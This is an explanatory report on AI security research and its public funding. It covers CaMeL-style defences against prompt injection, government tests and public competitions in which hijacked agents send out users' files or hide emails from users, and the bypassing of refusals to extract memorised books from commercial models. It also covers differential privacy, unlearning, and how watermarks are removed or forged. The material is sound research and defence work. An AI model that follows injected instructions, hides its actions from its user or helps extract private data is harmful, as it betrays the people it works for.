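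Each agent had followed its own rules, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. They ran 949 attack tests on each of the five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the new version. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, supported the work.

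GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of general security, since stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed. Their fix also covers only agents in a hierarchy with one agent at the top. Agents from different organisations may have no such hierarchy, and ARIA's Scaling Trust programme funds research on how such agents can interact securely.

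Another difficulty arises when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL on a task to read a file and do exactly what it said. With the permission rules off, the privileged model wrote a plan that could carry out any instruction it found, including an attacker's. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the reruns, but its usefulness fell sharply. A benefits office faces this problem daily, because claimants often email it with requests. The office itself has to decide which requests a claimant may make, because labels don't determine that.

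An attacker can also mislead the quarantined model into choosing the wrong branch of a valid plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan says to release a file when a letter contains a court order, a forged order could get the file released. CaMeL also does not ensure that a summary is true. A hidden instruction could make the quarantined model leave out an important fact, and the caseworker might then reject a valid claim even though the agent made no forbidden tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists such manipulated output among the design's gaps, along with its trust in the user's first request and leaks through indirect signals.

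### Government tests of hijacked agents

In January 2025, the US government's testing centre, now called CAISI, published an early study of these attacks, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. According to the study, the centre used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

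Staff then developed new attacks with testers from AISI. They wrote the attacks using a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured success on the others, so a high score couldn't come just from tailoring attacks to particular tasks. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the bank, Slack and travel settings, which they weren't designed for. The agent was the same throughout, so the first result had greatly underestimated its weakness.

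The centre also added tests of data theft, in which the injected instruction told the agent to send all the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. The agent frequently followed the new instructions. A hijacked agent can leak anything its tools can reach, including new records, whereas a model can leak from memory only what it saw in training.

An average success rate is a poor measure of the danger of data theft. Suppose one attack works half the time and leaks one record, while another works 2% of the time and leaks 100,000. The average success rate is 26%, but the expected loss per attempt is half a record for the first attack and 2,000 records for the second. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results separately for each attacker goal.

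### Public attack competitions

AISI has also sponsored competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sponsored. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, competing for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated situations, and every model failed in every situation at least once.

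Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For attempts to obtain confidential information, the figures were 29.8% and 7.8%. An office that tested its assistant only by chatting with it would miss the more effective type of attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final message also had to give no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary for the user.

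The 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times, and 8,648 of the attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that models from different developers share a weakness.

These rates don't show that security improved between the two competitions. The models were different, the later attacks had to stay hidden, and the earlier percentages counted success per session rather than per attempt. The later competition also let attackers see the whole conversation before writing the hidden text, which a real attacker could rarely do, but its attackers couldn't adapt to the agent over several turns.

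The competition continued through August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in early 2026, April, June, July and August, in which attackers tried to steal or destroy data, take over systems and move money. It also describes a three-week contest, sponsored by several developers, that tests complete agent products. Testing the whole product is closer to real use because its filters and permissions may stop an attack that would fool the model alone.

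### Why repeated attempts matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% |

The first and last rows use the lowest and highest success rates from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Even at the lowest rate, against the most resistant model, an attacker would probably succeed within 139 attempts, and a program could send that many emails in minutes.

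Real attempts aren't fully independent. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, almost all the attacks would have succeeded at least once. But four attacks that each worked 71% of the time and one that never worked would produce the same two averages. Repeating an attack that never works doesn't help, although an attacker who learns from failures can switch to another.

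The formula also shows why an office should watch for failed attempts. In the 1% case, an office that blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails would cut the attacker's chance of success from 63% to about 10%, as long as it noticed the failures and the attacker couldn't change address. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason.

### What public money adds

Companies would probably pay for better filters anyway, so public money is more useful for work that helps buyers compare products or that every developer can use.

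Independent tests are useful because a developer can choose which attacks to include in its own results, and Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading that choice can be. In the later Gray Swan competition, each participating developer received the attack data for its own models and the open-weight models. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, received all the data, so they can make comparisons between developers that the developers can't. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the centre will use the data to improve its own security measurements.

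The competition is only partly independent, because developers help pay for it. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder for them to favour or target a company, but sponsors could still influence which scenarios were included. Government testers have interests too. Part of CAISI's job is to compare US systems with foreign rivals, and it found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. The most vulnerable model in the competition came from Google, a US company, so a model's nationality is not a reliable guide to its security.

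Shared benchmarks can be cheap to produce. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing errors in AgentDojo and extending it, then released the result publicly as the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. The later competition offered $40,000 in prizes, less than AISI's smallest Challenge Fund grant, though running it also required staff and computing power. Because fixed tests soon become outdated, governments need to keep funding the development of new attacks.

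Standards could turn this research into requirements that buyers can use. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies how they measure and improve the security of AI agents, to help it write guidelines and evaluation methods, according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* quotes CAISI's view that security concerns in US government agencies "hinder adoption today", so the government has its own reason as a customer to pay for better agent security.

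As with prizes, a fixed list of attacks would be a poor basis for a standard. A better standard would be based on what an agent can still do after it reads text from an untrusted source, because an inspector can check the agent's permissions without predicting the next attack. Universities taking part in AI Forge could help by developing designs that meet such a standard while sacrificing less usefulness than CaMeL. Without such designs, a benefits office may have to choose between an assistant that attackers can hijack by email and one that fails at much of its work.

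## Protection against data extraction

Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove it from a model that has memorised it, so the most reliable defences work before or during training. They either reduce how often the model trains on the text or limit how much it can learn from it.

### Three kinds of leak

People use "data extraction" for three problems. In training-data extraction, someone gets a model to reproduce text from its training data. In a prompt or document leak, a working system reveals the instructions or files that its software has just given it. For example, the benefits assistant might search another claimant's file and quote from it in a reply. The office can prevent this with the same limits on permissions that protect against prompt injection.

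In model copying, someone sends a model many questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The copier gains the model's abilities rather than personal records, and the developer is harmed most. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to pay for defences, such as limiting the number of questions or hiding the model's reasoning. Training-data extraction has a stronger case for public funding.

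### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) treats extraction as proof of memorisation, because the text could only have come from the weights. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the passage was not memorised, since a different prompt might have worked.

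A match has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. Any model might write "I am writing to inform you that" without having memorised a particular letter. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. If a model gave each correct token a 50% chance, it would produce all 50 in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts.

Models memorise more when they are larger and when text is repeated in the training data, according to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026). *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, among similar languages, models memorise more in those with less training text. A government that works in a small language may therefore face a greater risk than tests in English suggest.

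### Finding out that a record was used

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can do harm even if the attacker recovers no text. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, showing that a woman's record was in the training data would reveal her diagnosis. The attacker needs a copy of the record or a good guess at it, whereas extraction can reveal text the attacker has never seen.

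In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test one of the strongest known attacks. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

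The attack scored below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Training a small model on half as much data, but with two passes through it, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. The researchers found no correlation between the attack's success and extraction, so developers need to test for both. The models tested had at most about a billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models, but most attackers would lack the resources for an attack this thorough.

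### From GPT-2 to commercial models

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that extraction was a practical threat. The researchers selected 1,800 passages written by OpenAI's GPT-2 that looked memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the extracted text appeared in only one training document. An NSF grant paid for part of the work.

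A model can memorize a small number of passages even if, on average, it predicts its training text only slightly better than new text. GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on its training text. Before this study, many researchers assumed that a model would leak training data only if this difference was large.

Recent studies mostly test whether models have memorised books, because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from a collection of almost 200,000 books, but it had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages that it reproduced at least half the time covered 43% of that book, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. A model that memorises little on average could therefore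 still have memorised a particular person's medical record.

Companies add filters to their commercial systems and train the models to refuse. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these safeguards prevent extraction. The table gives the paper's best results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

| System | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass a refusal first? | Cost of the main run |
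|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

Most of their other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a control, they tried to extract a novel published after the models' training and recovered nothing. The settings differed between systems, so the table can't show which one memorises most. The researchers ran the tests in August and September 2025, and developers have since replaced these models. One of the researchers had an NSF fellowship.

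These results don't show how often a model would leak a private letter. Famous books have many copies and quotations online, while a claimant's letter may appear in the training data only once. The GPT-2 study is better evidence that a model can leak text found in a single document, but GPT-2 was trained on each document about 12 times.

Weak tests can also exaggerate the problem. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another study of books, reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counted matches of only five words. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the passage, and for a typical book the models produced about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so some matches would be likely even if the model had never seen the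 book. Cooper co-wrote both of the other book studies and so isn't a neutral critic, but researchers can easily test the objection by running the same procedure on text the model can't have seen, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends.

### Leaks in ordinary use

Most studies measure what training data a determined attacker can extract. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared this with what models reproduce when nobody is attacking them. The researchers used three open models with public training data, so they could search that data for every passage the models wrote. The Danish government funded part of the work.

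When the prompt was an everyday sentence, the longest match with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens, versus 25 to 32 under attack. At most 0.03% of answers were complete copies of at least 50 tokens, versus 0.14–0.52% under attack. With no prompt, or just one common word, the models copied about as much as under attack in three of four comparisons, and more in some. Most of what they copied in these cases was software licences, code and templates that recur throughout the training data.

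An office whose staff ask ordinary questions therefore faces a much smaller risk than one that lets strangers query its model. But 0.03% of a million answers is still 300, and the office would need to know whether any of them contained personal details.

### Removing duplicates

Developers can remove repeated text before training, which is cheap and doesn't usually make the model less useful. If the same letter appears in 50 backups, the training algorithm adjusts the weights towards it 50 times in each pass through the data, rather than once if only one copy is left.

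OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but Carlini and colleagues still extracted hundreds of passages from the model. Removing duplicate documents misses a paragraph that appears in many different documents, or a phone number repeated within one page. A program that looks for exact copies also misses two letters that differ only in their dates. More thorough searches catch more of these cases, but they can't protect a passage that the model memorises from a single copy. Carlini and colleagues recommend careful deduplication but say that it can't prevent every attack.

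### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, including records that nobody has identified as sensitive. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, M the training method, and S any set of models it might produce. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

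The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference, and a model trained this way could learn nothing from its data. At ε = 2, one record can make a result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. δ (delta) allows a small extra probability beyond that limit, so developers choose a tiny value.

To get this guarantee, developers change how the model learns:

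1. The training program picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to predict that record better.
3. It shrinks, or "clips", any gradient longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total.
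5. It uses the noisy total to adjust the weights, then starts again with a new batch.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise hides much of that movement. Patterns shared by many records survive. If 250,000 records in a batch each push a weight by 0.01 in the same direction, they push it by 2,500 in total, so noise with a typical size of 0.6 hardly matters. A single record containing one man's address can push the weight by at most 1. An accounting program adds up the possible privacy loss over all the batches to find ε and δ for the whole training run.

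### What the guarantee means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker examines a finished model and guesses whether a man's letter was in its training data. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker would answer "yes". If the letter was there, the probability of a "yes" is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives:

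true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly says "yes" for 1% of outsiders can correctly say "yes" for at most 7.4% of people whose letters the developer used. The next table ignores δ.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 or more | No useful limit |

Even at ε = 2, a "yes" can be informative. If half of the people the attacker checks were in the training data, up to 88% of the "yes" answers could be correct. If only one in 1,000 was in the data, fewer than 1% of the "yes" answers would be correct.

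The same formula limits extraction. Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a man's case number from a model trained without his letter. Training on the letter raises that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. This limit holds no matter how many questions the attacker asks, even if they have the model's weights.

### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion parameters. Its developers used differential privacy throughout pre-training, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in nine billion. They tested whether the model would reproduce the rest of a training passage when given its beginning, using roughly a million passages. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no exact or close copies. All the earlier Gemma models tested, which were trained without differential privacy, had memorised a detectable amount.

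The protection came at a high cost in quality. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also used a newer training method, so differential privacy doesn't explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. The large drop in general knowledge fits an earlier warning from Carlini and colleagues that differential privacy makes models miss rare parts of their data. Training with differential privacy treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail.

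A benefits office could instead take a capable commercial model and use differential privacy only when training it further on the office's records. This would protect claimants' letters and keep much of the model's ability. It would not protect people whose details the developer had already collected from the web, so calling such a model "private" would be misleading.

### Who or what the guarantee protects

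The definition protects one "record", and the developer decides what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. Its developers joined short documents together and split long ones to fill these sequences. One person's medical history could therefore span several sequences.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a person's details appear in two protected sequences, the ε for that person doubles to 4, and the highest true-positive rate an attacker could achieve at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 7.4% to about 55%. With three sequences, ε is 6 and the guarantee sets no useful limit. Some documents could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, and its guarantee treats each repeat as separate. The tests found no memorisation, but this worst-case calculation shows that a person's guaranteed protection can be weaker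 than the published ε suggests.

An office with claimant numbers can improve protection by treating each claimant's whole file as a single record, so that the training program clips the file's total effect. This usually requires more noise for the same ε, because each file contains more text and there are fewer files than letters. The method would still not protect details about the claimant in other people's files, such as a neighbour's complaint.

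### Unlearning

Unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. It would be useful when someone asks an office to delete their records, or when a developer finds out too late that its data included stolen files. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, but for a leading model this is too expensive to do for every request.

Methods that require less computation adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted text. The model may then refuse or answer wrongly when asked directly, even though its weights still hold the information. A different question, or a little further training, may bring the text back. Cooper describes a similar result from experiments on ChatGPT, in which further training led it to reproduce news articles that it wouldn't normally output. ChatGPT's developers had trained it to behave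 as a chatbot and hadn't tried to make it unlearn those articles, but the result shows that a model can retain text that it has stopped producing.

To confirm that unlearning has worked, testers would have to show that the model behaves like one that never saw the data. Extraction tests cover only the questions that testers think of. Membership inference is also a weak check, since even a very compute-intensive attack performed poorly for Hayes and colleagues. A 2025 position paper by Thaker and colleagues, cited in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), calls the standard unlearning tests weak measures of progress. Until better tests exist, an office that must be able to delete personal records would be safer keeping them in a searchable database and out of the model's training data.

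### Publicly funded work

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is for organisations that buy or build differentially private software. It arranges the questions to ask in a "privacy pyramid", describes common mistakes and supplies example code. NIST's announcement gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. A buyer needs to know the values of ε and δ, and what counts as a record, before believing such a promise. NIST published a draft in December 2023 and the final version in March 2025. Guidance like this is a good use of public money, because vendors gain little by helping customers find fault with their claims.

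The UK and US governments also launched joint prize competitions for privacy technology in July 2022, according to UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*. The prize pool was $1.6 million (£1.3 million), as reported by CSIAC, a US defence information centre. Teams had to train models on sensitive data from several organisations without the organisations sharing it. One track was about detecting financial crime and the other about predicting a person's risk of infection in a pandemic. Both used artificial data in place of real records.

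In the first phase, judges chose 12 technical papers from 76 entries and awarded $157,000, according to NIST. The two governments announced the final winners in March 2023 (White House, 2023).

NSF's Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice programme funds longer projects, with Intel, Broadcom, NIST and the Federal Highway Administration as partners. Biometric Update's *US science foundation to award $23M for ‘privacy-preserving’ tech* reported a plan for 26 awards worth $23 million. The first round gave 10 teams $10.4 million over three years, according to NSF. The projects cover fields such as healthcare, transport and farming, and the teams include companies that could use the results.

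Only part of this work protects against data extraction. Many of the projects use federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their records, or secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without sharing their data. These methods protect records while organisations work together, but they do not stop the finished model from memorising a record and later reproducing it in its output. To prevent that, a team would need to add differential privacy or another defence.

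The programme's awards average about $1 million each, which is also small for research on private pre-training. Google used 2,048 specialised chips to train VaultGemma, which is still a small model. University teams could more realistically work on the mathematics, on protecting all of a person's records during further training, or on better tests of unlearning. They would need shared computing power or a developer's help to find out whether differential privacy can work in a much larger model without such a loss of quality.

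## Watermarking AI-generated content

A language model often has several reasonable choices for its next word and picks one at random. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence those picks. Some of the largest developers adopted text watermarking in 2026, mainly because EU law now requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

### Counting marked words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a scheme that researchers still use as a point of comparison. In the version with a secret key, the software repeats four steps for each word (strictly, each token):

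1. It feeds the key and the preceding word into a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to mark a fixed share of the vocabulary, such as a quarter. A different preceding word gives a different set of marked words.
3. It adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every marked word.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities and picks the next word at random, as usual.

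The bonus multiplies the weight of each marked word by e^δ, which is about 7.4 at δ = 2. It has the most effect when the model has many equally good words to choose from, raising the chance of picking a marked one from 25% to 71%. If the model gives an unmarked word a 99% probability, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it still picks that word at least 93% of the time.

The detector doesn't need the model. It repeats the first two steps for each word in a text, counts how many words were marked, and calculates:

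z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of words, γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the software marks each time, and g is the number of marked words in the text. A person writing without the key would use about γT marked words by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which is how much the count typically differs from γT by chance.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is marked, a 200-word text would contain an average of 50 marked words by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, the z-score is 40 ÷ 6.1, or about 6.5. Chance alone would produce such a result in fewer than one text in a billion.

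Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which a 200-word text reaches with 75 marked words. By their formula, this wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 human texts. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation for this example gives about 6 in 100,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also reports measured false alarm rates consistently above those predicted. Repetition can cause more false alarms. If "agreement" happens to be a marked word after "tenancy", a letter that uses "tenancy agreement" twelve times gains twelve marked words from one coincidence. Counting each pair of words only once fixes this.

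The researchers tested the scheme on a small open model with passages of about 200 tokens. With a quarter of the vocabulary marked, the detector found 72.9% of watermarked passages at a bonus of δ = 1, 99.4% at δ = 2 and all of them at δ = 5, with no false alarms among about 500 human texts. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that a large bonus makes the writing worse because the model picks almost only marked words.

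Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge grants from DARPA, the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, NSF and the NSF-funded TRAILS institute, and support from Capital One, Amazon and Open Philanthropy. The DARPA money came from GARD, a programme on defending AI against deception.

### Watermarks that leave the odds unchanged

Google DeepMind designed its text watermark, SynthID-Text, to avoid favouring any word overall. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it picks each word with a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the model draws eight candidates at random from its own probabilities, with repeats allowed. A secret key and the preceding four words determine three scores for each candidate, each 0 or 1. The candidates are paired, and the one with the higher first score in each pair advances,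 with ties settled at random. The second score decides the next round and the third decides the final, whose winner becomes the next word. To detect the watermark, a program averages the scores of all the words in a text. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

A single round shows why the odds don't change. Suppose the model would write "letter" half the time and "notice" the other half. If the key gives "letter" a 1 and "notice" a 0, "letter" wins unless both draws are "notice", so its probability is 75%. With the scores reversed, its probability is 25%, and with equal scores it stays at 50%. Averaged over all possible keys, "letter" still appears half the time.

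The DeepMind team generally used 30 rounds. Running every round would take more than a billion candidates per word, but software can calculate the result directly. This slowed text generation by 0.57% on a model with 7 billion weights.

To check whether watermarking affected quality, Google sent a random share of questions from users of its Gemini chatbot to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which could easily be chance. People who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference. These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy users, but they don't measure how often the detector works on text that people have copied and edited. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that new Claude models will use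 a version of the same method.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an earlier method of this kind in 2022. For each possible next word, the key produces a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. A word with p = 0.5 and r = 0.8 gets 0.64, so the software picks it over a word with p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, which gets 0.35. If r is truly random, the software picks each word with exactly probability p, so the watermark is what *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls unbiased.

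However, the key and the preceding words together determine each choice, so someone who asked the same question a thousand times might notice that the answers varied too little. Cryptographers therefore aim for a stronger property, undetectability, which means that nobody without the key can tell marked from unmarked text with any realistic amount of computing power, however many answers they collect. One method leaves the opening of a text unmarked until it contains so many random choices that the same opening will almost certainly never occur again, then combines that opening with the key to choose the words that follow. This requires longer texts. Undetectability also doesn't make a watermark hard to remove, and in simple versions of this method an edit to the opening destroys it.

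### Images and sound

Image watermarks spread a faint pattern over the whole picture, which works because a pixel's brightness can change by as little as 1%. Words can't be changed that slightly, so text watermarks influence a series of word choices instead.

A simple image watermark uses a secret key to assign +1 or −1 to each of a million pixels, then raises or lowers each pixel's brightness accordingly by one level out of 255. A detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by its +1 or −1 and averages the results. If pixels typically differ from the average by 50 levels, the result for an unmarked picture is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel out. The watermark adds 1 to the result, or 20 standard deviations. A text would need far more than 200 words to give such a clear result.

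This simple pattern fails if someone crops or resizes the picture, because the detector can no longer match the pixels to the pattern. Newer systems train one neural network to add a pattern and another to find it after such changes. Audio watermarks are similar small changes to the sound wave. Software can also add either kind to a finished file, including a real photograph, so a watermark on a picture doesn't prove that AI created the whole scene.

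OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company already attached signed records to its images, but these can disappear when someone takes a screenshot, while a watermark in the pixels may survive. Google has since opened its detector to the public. International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide* reports that the detector recognises images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and handles about a million requests a day. It can't recognise content from companies that don't use SynthID, such as Meta and Microsoft.

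### Short, predictable and edited text

In the green-list scheme, the z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. If 45% of the words are marked (“green”) and chance would give 25%, a text reaches z = 4 at 75 words. If the subject leaves so little choice of words that only 30% are marked, the text reaches z = 4 at 1,200 words.

Watermarking can fail when a passage leaves almost no choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their watermark's failures often involved fixed formats, such as lists of times, or text that the model had memorised. One watermarked passage that nearly copied a news report scored −1.13, below the average for human writing. Sums and many lines of computer code also leave almost no choice, because a different word would be wrong.

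In October 2026, OpenAI announced textGrain, a text watermark for EU users. The table gives OpenAI's test results, as reported by Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* and Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*. OpenAI set the detector so that it wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts.

| Watermarked text | Share detected |
|---|---|
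| 200 tokens, unedited | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | About 95% |
| 400 tokens in a separate editing test, before editing | About 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

The unedited results come from subjects such as psychology, and OpenAI found much lower rates for mathematics.

Small edits weaken a watermark so much partly because replacing a word also changes the context for the words after it. In the example with 90 marked words out of 200, suppose an editor replaces 50 words at random. Only about 56% of the words would be unchanged and still follow an unchanged word. The expected number of marked words falls to about 73 and z to 3.7, just below the threshold. If the marking depends on the preceding four words, as in the SynthID-Text experiments, only 24% of the words would be unchanged and still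 follow four unchanged words.

Watermarks are much harder to remove from longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues analyzed a strict version of their scheme, in which half the vocabulary is marked and the model uses only marked words. They calculated that a 1,000-word text would still have a detection score of about 6.3 after an attacker changed 200 words in the most damaging way.

Translation can remove a watermark or add one. Running a watermarked letter through another company's translator changes all its words, so the watermark is lost. When Claude translates a letter that a person wrote, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that human writing can test positive after Claude has only proofread it, although Anthropic expects light corrections to leave too little to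 detect.

A benefits office should therefore not treat a watermark as a sign of fraud. If a claimant wrote an honest letter in Polish and used Claude to translate it, the translation would test positive. A fraudulent letter written by AI might not test positive if the sender had paraphrased it.

### Forged marks and open models

A watermark that survives editing also remains when the edits are dishonest. Suppose the office's assistant writes a watermarked letter and a fraudster changes only the bank account number. The detector would still correctly show that the office's model helped write the letter, and a claimant might take this as proof that the letter was genuine.

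Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, found that across the available methods, marks that survive editing can be forged, while marks that nobody can forge, such as digital signatures, are easy to remove. Using both helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a fraudster can delete the signature, change an account number in the text and leave the watermark in place. Puccetti works at Italy's National Research Council and wrote the study under a contract with the EU.

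An attacker can also try to work out the marking rules and write false text that carries a company's watermark. In the green-list scheme, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 sets of marked words if the set depends on one preceding token, and 2.5 billion if it depends on two. Using more preceding tokens makes the rules harder to learn but lets each edit damage more of the watermark, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest two or three for the basic scheme. They also suggest choosing at random among several keys, which hides the pattern further but requires the detector to run one test per key.

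None of this applies to a person who runs an open-weight model. The software that picks the words adds the watermark, and anyone who has the weights can use different software. A developer could try to train the model to choose marked words more often, but users can retrain it. Leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in AISI's hacking tests, so a fraudster who needs a convincing letter may lose little by switching to an open-weight model.

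### Whether any watermark can be unremovable

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that "strong" watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the content significantly worse. The theorem applies even if the attacker doesn't know the key or which scheme the developer used. It assumes that the attacker can do two things:

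- judge whether a changed version is still a good answer to the original request;
- make random changes that often enough preserve quality, and that could in time lead from the original to almost any other good answer.

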